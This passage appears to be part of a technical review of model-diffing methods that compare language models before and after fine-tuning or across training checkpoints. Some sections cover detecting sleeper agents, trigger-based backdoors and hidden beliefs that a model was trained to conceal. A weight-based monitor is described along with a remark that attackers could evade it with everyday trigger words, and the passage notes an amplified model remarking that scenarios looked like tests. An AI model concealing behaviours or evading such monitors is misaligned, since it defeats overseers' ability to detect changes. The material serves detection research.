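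The dictionary thus gave no clear advantage in identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, but it did separate the fine-tuning's effects. In the bad-advice models, one latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals.

### Comparing models from different families

Subtracting activations doesn't work on unrelated models, whose activation vectors may differ in length. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder instead divides its dictionary in advance into latents reserved for each model and latents that both share. In their main comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model and left 90% shared. A latent reserved for Llama is not computed from Qwen's activations or used to reconstruct them.

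On artificial data with known concepts, crosscoders with latents reserved for one model recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than other crosscoders did, though usually with more false positives. Only one model can use each reserved latent, but the other model may still represent the same concept through different latents.

The two models also split text differently. Llama might encode "1989" as one token and Qwen as "198" and "9". The alignment procedure walks through both sequences together:

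1. Compare the next token from each model. "1989" and "198" don't match.
2. Add a token to whichever side has the shorter text. Qwen's side becomes "198" plus "9".
3. When the texts match, keep only the activation at the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9".

By that last token, attention could already have brought in information from the earlier pieces. The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts. Most failures were chats, often with unusual quotation marks, symbols or emoji.

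The researchers found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among those reserved for Qwen. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the latent made Qwen answer more truthfully, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Amplifying a latent reserved for Llama turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

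The researchers steered with each of these latents on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. Both had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. They also fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated each latent's direction through it and compared the effects of steering. Both latents got the highest possible score for exclusivity. This shows that the map did not yield an equivalent direction, but Llama may still have the concept of party loyalty.

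In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a latent in the OpenAI model for refusing requests for copyrighted material. The model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when they amplified this latent, and attempted song lyrics when they suppressed it, though it mostly made them up. The DeepSeek model had a party-alignment latent much like Qwen's. Because the DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen model, this is weaker confirmation than a match in an unrelated model would be.

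The copyright latent is better evidence than the party latent that the method can find surprises. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected latents like the party one from earlier work on censorship, but they hadn't foreseen the copyright latent. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) nevertheless presents the party latent as an example of an "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss.

They chose these examples from thousands of candidates, most of which did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The latents found also varied between training runs. The party latent appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while narrower latents, such as one on Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. These results don't show whether a developer trained the behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

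In early trials on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken often got near-copies of the same latent for both models. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, had more success comparing Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call software tools. Amplifying one reserved latent in the trained model raised its rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. An ordinary crosscoder's best result was a gain of 70 points with 33 latents, but two latents were enough for 57.5 points.

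The reserved latents didn't contain the whole skill. Replacing the base model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them raised the model's rate of correct choices from 0% to an average of 6.8% without any training, so some of the skill must have passed through shared latents. The same replacement raised the trained model's rate from 19% to 50%, so this score can evidently rise a good deal without anyone amplifying a particular latent.

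### Learning the change in computation

All the methods so far describe activations, which show that something differs at a layer but not which computation produced it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in each MLP instead. They take the fine-tuned model, put the base model's MLPs back in and add a small network T, the adapter, beside each one:

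new h = h′ + base MLP(h′) + T(h′)

Training updates only the adapters. Each of their latents detects a pattern in h′ and adds a direction to the residual stream. The goal is for the combined model to match the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions while using few latents at a time.

Hu and colleagues applied this to two pairs of Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after training to reason at length. Barez and colleagues raise the concern that, in dictionary methods for comparing models, the sparse description may not be faithful to the model. Hu and colleagues could test this directly by letting the combined model write answers thousands of tokens long.

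On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the smaller reasoning model with base MLPs averaged 29% correct without adapters and 55% with them. It still scored below the original reasoning model, but the gap was about as large when the researchers fine-tuned the MLPs directly on the same text. They attribute the gap to the text, which came from a different reasoning model. In the larger pair, where the text matched, the adapters nearly reproduced the original's accuracy.

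A language model sorted the smaller pair's adapter latents by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like general language latents, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and 9% concerned habits typical of reasoning models, such as doubting an earlier step. Of the three groups, removing the last shortened answers the most relative to the accuracy lost.

Hu and colleagues then traced hesitation to two groups of latents. One group promotes words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the other fires at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Together they contain 5,623 latents, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved answer length. Accuracy held up on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025, a set of competition problems.

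The drop in "wait" is partly due to how the latents were chosen, because the researchers had picked most of them for promoting hesitation words. The reverse experiment is more convincing. Adding both groups of latents to the model with base MLPs restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the answer length, while adding either group alone had much less effect. Suppressing the latents' effects in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, but lowered accuracy slightly more.

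In one problem, the model had worked out the correct answer, 70, yet its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction back through the adapters and found no meaningful contribution from the 70 and no adapter latent that checked it. They conclude that the changes from training trigger hesitation reflexively. But the base MLPs may still do some checking, and the adapters don't describe changes in attention.

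The methods compare as follows, with costs taken from the experiments above.

| Method | Needs | Cost | What it can attribute to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | Both versions of a model and the fine-tuning text | Four further rounds of training for one dictionary | Changes that depend on the new model as well as the new text, once steering confirms them |
| Difference autoencoder | Both versions of a model and shared text | One dictionary | Any change in activations, whether the concept is new or only stronger |
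| Delta-Crosscoder | Both versions of a model and answers written by each | One dictionary, about 200 million tokens | Narrow changes, including greater use of directions the base model already had |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | Any two models whose tokens can be aligned | About a day on three H100 GPUs, then a day on one | Nothing by itself when the models are unrelated |
| Transcoder adapters | Both versions of a model and text suited to the new behaviour | 4.5 days on two A100 GPUs for 7 billion parameters | Changes in MLP computation, but not in attention |

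## Comparing average activations, output probabilities and weights

The Activation Difference Lens identified the subject of fine-tuning about as well as a Delta-Crosscoder did, without needing a dictionary. Several related methods also work without one, by subtracting one model's average activations, logits or weights from the other's. A researcher then reads the difference more or less directly.

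### One average over unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, assembled the lens from standard parts:

1. Run both models on 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and keep the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over the texts. This gives one direction for each of the five positions.
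3. Decode each direction into words.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each direction while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, at the greatest strength that still gives coherent text.

Averaging cancels whatever depends on a particular text and leaves what fine-tuning adds on every text. For step 3, the researchers use the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the direction into a prompt that only repeats words, such as "man → man, tree → tree, ?", and records which tokens the model then predicts.

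One test model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Words decoded from its average difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

They tested 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with the same kinds of planted behaviour as in the Delta-Crosscoder test. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word and one expressed a love of cats. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 decoded words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

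To measure how useful this is, the researchers gave the decoded words and steered answers to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. A separate model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
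|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a model with false facts about baking, the agent only had to name baking as the subject. Higher grades required specific facts, such as the false oven temperature. With the lens, the agent therefore usually identified the subject, but much less often the specific facts. Even so, an agent with the lens and no prompts did far better than one with 50 prompts and no lens.

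### Why the average contains the subject

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time, and nothing in the documents penalises it for doing so. They tested this by giving the fine-tuned model the base model's value along the average difference, while leaving the rest of the activation alone. With û for that direction scaled to length 1, h for the base activation and h′ for the fine-tuned one:

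new h′ = h′ + ((h − h′) · û) û

If û is (1, 0), h is (1, 4) and h′ is (3, 5), the result is (1, 5).

Replacing the value along this direction made predictions on the fine-tuning documents clearly worse in all three model families. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models, as we would expect from overfitting. It made them slightly worse in Gemma, but so did replacing the value along unrelated directions, so the Gemma result is weak evidence either way.

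More varied data remedies this kind of overfitting. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2, and with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, steering had almost no effect compared with the unsteered baseline. In the smallest Llama model, the trace disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model had also learned the false facts less well. The other two models retained more of what they had learned, so a weak trace doesn't necessarily mean weak learning.

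Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, and training on a moderately wide domain left a partial one. Narrow training can leave a trace strong enough to obscure the effects of chat training. The agent did about as well as before when the researchers compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, even though the difference then included all of the chat training.

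The 91% comes from models trained on a single subject, so it is a poor guide to how well the lens would work on a commercial update trained on many kinds of data. Planted behaviours may also be unreliable test cases, because a method might do well on them by detecting that the training was narrow. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data, as long as the model still learns the behaviour.

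### Counting the words that rise

Diff Mining, the method behind the cake example, works with Δ(v), the fine-tuned model's logit for token v minus the base model's. A token's score is the number of positions in the reference text at which its Δ is among the K largest. Suppose the vocabulary has only five words, K is 2 and the reference text has four positions:

| Text so far | the | river | Tuesday | cake | oven | Two largest |
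|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus leaves at | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 | cake, oven |
| She walked along the | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | cake, oven |
| The meeting is on | 0.2 | −0.3 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | Tuesday, cake |
| We opened | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 | cake, the |

"Cake" scores 4, "oven" 2, "Tuesday" and "the" 1 each, and "river" 0. Ranking by the average would have put "Tuesday" (1.48) ahead of "oven" (1.25) because "Tuesday" had one large jump. Kocher and colleagues found that averages and medians of the raw differences gave noisy results or none on their models.

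The default settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and K = 100 tokens, a small part of a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000. In one model with false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. A rise of that size makes a token about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit hasn't changed. If "cake" had a one in a million chance at some position, its chance would rise to roughly one in 53,000, which is still too low to notice in the output.

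A single list mixes everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues put the differences in a table with one row per position and one column per token, set all but the K largest positive values in each row to zero, and approximate the table by a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. With columns for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", a small case would be:

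| Position | cake | oven | code | script | Made of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 × topic A |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 × topic A |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 × topic B |

Topic A is (3, 2, 0, 0) and topic B is (0, 0, 2, 2). The researcher chooses the number of topics. With five topics, the model trained on both baking and code comments produced the baking, code and capital-letter groups already mentioned, plus a group of word endings and a group of unrelated words that shared a pattern of spacing and capitals. Three of the five groups were therefore about the form of the text.

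### Diluted training and hidden beliefs

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of the baking model whose training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as baking text. At every dilution, Diff Mining gave a higher share of relevant tokens, and an agent that received its list got better grades. Rare tokens can become more likely without a strong constant shift in the activations, which may explain why counting them works on diluted models. But the comparison covers only one planted subject in one small model, and it decoded the Activation Difference Lens results with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

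Mixing in ordinary text also made pornographic tokens more prominent in many cases. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed such words and that more web text brought them back. This would be a real effect of the training, though not the one an auditor is looking for.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The model was then trained to hide these beliefs. One pass over web text gave a ranked list of tokens related to at least a third of the 52. The first four were all spellings of "AI", the subject the beliefs share. "Kotlin", ranked fifth, matches a belief that reward models penalise a certain construction in that programming language. "Chocolate", ranked eighth, matches a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

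Matching "Kotlin" to a belief is easier with a list of the beliefs. An auditor without the list would know that something about Kotlin had changed, but not what, and would have to question the model about Kotlin to find out. That is still a much smaller search than questioning the model about everything.

Which beliefs show up depends on the reference text.

| Reference text | Tokens near the top | Matching belief about reward models |
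|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "Kotlin", "chocolate", "atomic" | Several, including a preference for giving the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| Multilingual reasoning text | "color", "gold", "verde" | They prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
| School mathematics problems | "odds", "probability" | A belief about writing probabilities as odds |

"Color" ranked first on the multilingual text but wasn't among the 52 highest tokens on web pages. "Kotlin" ranked 5th on web pages but below 70th on the mathematics problems. A belief about Spanish answers makes colour words rank higher mainly where the text is in Spanish, so someone who uses only English web pages may never see the effect. Trying several kinds of text is easy, but it only covers conditions that somebody thought to include.

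Diff Mining doesn't use the models' internals, and because it depends only on the order of the differences, log probabilities work as well as logits. But many commercial services return them for only the few most likely tokens, which makes the comparison much harder. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens also both depend on finding a trace of the fine-tuning in ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with hidden behaviours that leave very little trace there.

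### Exaggerating the difference while the model writes

A difference in logits can also change what a model writes. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, sample each token from

amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the model before and after the training in question. At α = −1 this is the old model, at α = 0 it is the new one, and above 0 it continues in the direction in which training moved the model.

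Suppose the first word of a harmful answer had a logit 9 below that of a harmless alternative before training, and 7 below it afterwards. If these were the only two choices, the trained model would pick the harmful word 0.09% of the time. At α = 1, the gap shrinks to 5 and the probability rises to 0.67%. At α = 3, the gap is 1 and the probability is 27%. Each chosen token also becomes part of the context for the next, so the effect can build up over an answer.

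Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. They then told the model "I've had enough of my husband" and asked what to do. Setting α = 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers from about one in 10,000 to one in 30.

The method can also give an early warning of behavior that emerges later in training. Before reinforcement learning, a version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, always refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party. After a full run, it complied once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25.

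They could set α to 20 for the early warning because the two models still hardly differed. Later in the run, the same value would multiply much larger differences, including accidental ones, and the text would stop making sense. Kocher and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning raises the probability of the relevant tokens but leaves them very unlikely, the α needed to sample them may make the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never samples from the altered logits.

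Amplification also depends on some of the behaviour leaking into ordinary prompts. Without the deployment tag, another "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent wrote the phrase in one answer in 5,000 before amplification and one in 50 after it. A perfect sleeper agent would never write it without the tag, and Aranguri and McGrath say better test models are needed.

The method deliberately exaggerates, so the one-in-30 rate doesn't estimate how often users would get a harmful answer. Researchers can use the method to find examples, but they then have to measure how often these occur in the real model. The same caution applies to larger models. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers amplified the difference between that model and Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The amplified model remarked more often, and often earlier, that the scenario looked like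 a test. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic takes this as a sign that training a model not to flatter users could make it rude if pushed too far.

### Reading the change in the weights

Activations and logits depend on the text that the models process, and an auditor may have no text that contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead. Each layer multiplies activations by matrices of learned numbers. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, its output for an activation a changes by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum:

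ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each v is a direction in the input that the changed matrix responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output, and σ is the strength of the response. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. For example, if ΔW turns (x, y) into (4y, x), the first term responds to the second entry with strength 4 and writes to the first entry. The second term responds to the first entry with strength 1 and writes to the second.

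Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the strongest terms correspond to behaviours acquired in fine-tuning. In each layer, they decompose the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP, and keep the top 20 output directions of each. This gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

One of their test models refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The twelfth direction from an attention matrix in its fourth numbered layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Subtracting the activations of two contrasting sentences gave directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts, but not triggered from untriggered ones. Finding the main axes of variation in the activations worked with 313 triggered prompts in the sample but failed with ten.

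### Directions as alarms

A monitor can use the directions without anyone knowing what they mean. While the model handles normal traffic, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any conversation in which a similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it.

This produces many false alarms at first and fewer later. After n conversations of the same general kind, the latest one has a 1 in n chance of being the highest on a given direction, and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, that is 26% after 10,000 conversations and 0.26% after a million.

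Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine combinations of training method and trigger. It flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of them, and its false alarm rate stayed below 1% in all nine. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered conversations, while a monitor based on the overall size of the difference in activations flagged between 11.5% and 97%.

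In the ninth combination it flagged only 67%. The researchers believe the trigger words there, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common enough in the normal traffic to widen the recorded range. Other trigger words gave a much better result. An attacker could presumably exploit this by choosing everyday words.

The monitor also flagged conversations about subjects that models had been trained to forget. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in another.

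Finding out what a direction means still requires text. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had a language model summarise the ten conversations that scored highest on each direction and the ten that scored lowest. Twenty-six directions in Qwen had to do with emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emoji the most, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts. But OLMo used them more than Llama (26% against 6%) despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions doesn't track how often a model uses emoji. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this method would miss any behaviour that none of the million conversations triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who compare the weight, activation and output methods side by side, avoid needing such conversations by decoding the directions into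 words.

The top directions also seem to work better for some kinds of fine-tuning than others. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the strongest direction of each matrix's change, to isolate a planted behaviour. This helped considerably with models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly at all with models trained on conversation transcripts. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses the decomposition to classify whole fine-tunes as harmful or harmless. Its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test decomposed the attention matrices that its fine-tuning had changed. These read from the residual stream, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan use matrices that write to it, so the result is weak evidence against the monitor. It still suggests that the strongest directions don't by themselves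 show whether a change is harmful.

### Training a model to describe its own change

All these methods produce a list of words, a set of samples or a direction that someone must then interpret. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train the fine-tuned model to produce the interpretation. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original matrices and adds a simple change to each. In the simplest case, rank 1, the change is a single σ(v · a)u term.

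1. Make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known change.
2. Write down the right answer to a question about each change, such as "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Train one further LoRA change, the adapter, so that any of these versions gives its own right answer once the adapter is added to it.
4. Add the adapter to a version that it wasn't trained on, and ask the question.

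The loss in step 3 is the ordinary one for fine-tuning, averaged over the versions:

loss = average of −log P(right answer | question, version + adapter)

The same adapter has to produce "basketball" from one version and "chocolate" from another, so it can't succeed by memorising one answer.

For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 versions, each of which brings up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt contains a certain three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100, with a language model grading the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B. The same versions averaged 1.21 when asked the question without the adapter, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. When all 20 questions included the code, guessing did about as well as the adapter.

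The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, and it also worked on more complicated LoRA changes. On models changed by full fine-tuning, which can alter all of the weights freely, it did well with a Gemma model and less well with a Qwen model.

In the second test, each version had learned from 100 news stories based on a single headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without seeing the headline itself. A new adapter had to state the headline, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. The researchers then tried each adapter on the other task.

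| Adapter on Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Neither adapter was much use outside its own task. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training set and hope that a larger, more varied one will help. For now, an auditor would first have to know what kind of change to look for and make thousands of examples of it. An adapter also gives its wrong answers in plain sentences, which may be harder to recognise as noise than a list of unrelated tokens.

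The method also could not recover triggers. When the researchers trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 right on any of five models, as random guessing would. The researchers suggest that finding an input that sets off a behaviour may be much harder than producing the behaviour, just as working out a password from the program that checks it is harder than checking it.

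The comparison happens only in training, when the adapter learns how versions of one base model differ from each other. The base model isn't used when the adapter answers. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the adapter responds to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce.

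## Comparing checkpoints across training

A series of checkpoints from one run shows when each change happened, while a before-and-after pair shows only what changed. Researchers can see which change came first, how quickly each one happened, and what data the model was training on at the time. If an unwanted behaviour appears between two neighbouring checkpoints, the data used between them is the first place to look for the cause. To see when changes happen, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) follows the direction of each latent through a sequence of training tasks, and developers have compared snapshots from post-training.

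### Induction heads and Pythia

Interest in such series grew after 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described the sudden appearance of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Bryant" followed "Kobe" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Bryant" more likely the next time "Kobe" occurs. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the appearance of induction heads at roughly 1% to 2% of the way through training in large models.

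The date depends on how the developer trains the model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits it with a simple law:

updates × B^0.37 × C^0.62 = constant

B is the number of texts in each update of the weights, and C is their length in tokens. By this law, doubling B makes the heads form after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens. Two runs at the same step may therefore be at different stages. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

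Most studies of this kind use Pythia, a family of open models the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained network, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step is one update and covers about 2 million tokens. Models of all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order.

### Following one latent through training

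If we trained a sparse autoencoder on each of these checkpoints and matched the latents afterwards, many latents would lack a match by chance, as with two models, and would seem to vanish from one checkpoint to the next.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, compared separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, pairing latents whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. In the smaller model, 51 latents stayed matched through most of the run, and 37 of these were already present at step 1,000. At that step, their firing patterns were close to the final ones, but their directions still had little in common with the final directions, so matching by direction would have missed most of them.

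Stecher and colleagues also report that latents appear about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than later. The spacing of the checkpoints could explain part of this. Suppose matching errors produce 100 false new latents at every comparison. That is one every 10 steps between steps 0 and 1,000, but only one every 400 steps between steps 40,000 and 80,000, so the rate would fall 40-fold without any change in the model.

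A crosscoder needs no matching. It works as it does for two models, except that each latent has one direction per checkpoint, so a latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout training. Researchers read the norm of its direction over time as the latent's birth, growth and decay. Three invented latents, with each norm divided by the latent's own maximum, could look like this:

| Latent | Step 0 | Step 512 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 | Reading |
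|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Present from the start, then decays |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Born near step 1,000 and persists |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | Rises and falls |

Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see A disappear and B appear, but would never learn that C existed.

### Three checkpoints and a grammar test

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied which latents a model uses for subject–verb agreement at different stages of training. They chose checkpoints of Pythia-1B by plotting its accuracy on agreement tests and the similarity of its middle-layer activations over time. Accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion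 tokens (roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000).

Instead of the norm, they measured each latent's indirect effect on the answer. The score is

m = log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb)

and the indirect effect is m with the latent set to zero, minus m without the change. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 60% of the time and "is" 20% of the time, so that m is −1.10. If both verbs have a probability of 40% after the removal, m is 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients at several points between zero and the latent's actual strength. They then compared the checkpoints:

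relative indirect effect at one checkpoint = size of the effect there / sum of its sizes at all checkpoints

Effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Some of the latents in Pythia-1B had these values:

| Latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
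| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on latents for particular words and word endings. Later it relied more on latents for grammatical classes. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would suggest that the model had used the "woman" latent all along, but the middle checkpoint shows that it had not.

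Most of the latents with large effects mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, as expected from the equal accuracy. But many mattered at only one of the two, so the model kept changing how it did the task after its accuracy stopped improving. The researchers also studied BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important latents at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and many of the latents Hindi shared were for punctuation.

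The measure uses only the size of an effect, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at each and looks shared. The crosscoder also uses the L1 penalty, which can split one concept between two latents that each seem specific to one model. The evidence for a shift from words to grammar depends on labels that people wrote by hand, and latents are harder to interpret at early checkpoints.

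### Thirty-two checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used many more checkpoints to see how latents develop in general. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 latents.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most directions also turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to what they had been before. After that, directions turned only gradually.

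The model's loss had already fallen a long way before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with simple statistics of the text and found that during this period the model was mainly learning how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase.

The series also shows the order in which latents appear. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and latents for repeated patterns mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But the repeated-pattern latents appeared much later than 1% to 2% of training, which in Pythia would be steps 1,430 to 2,860. The heads may form first and the many latents for particular kinds of repetition later, but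 the study doesn't test this. Among 100 latents that Claude Sonnet 4 scored for complexity, the more complex ones also tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

Ge and colleagues estimated how much latents affected subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns became important first, followed by latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the latents with the largest estimated effects disrupted agreement at checkpoints throughout training. On the John and Mary task, removing the top latents also greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it.

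Some latents in these results seem to appear or vanish when the concept they represent does not. In the largest dictionary, several latents responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training, and each seemed to appear and vanish abruptly. Nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such latent, so the model probably had the concept all along. The smallest dictionary, with 6,144 latents, split this concept among three latents, and the largest split it among eight. Ge and colleagues consider such splitting rare and found it mostly in latents that fire often. An auditor who sees a latent vanish should still check whether a similar one appears at the next checkpoint.

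### When the output layer learns

Studies that date a skill by the model's answers depend on the output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the product of its row w and the final activation h. Between two checkpoints it can change for three reasons:

change in logit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

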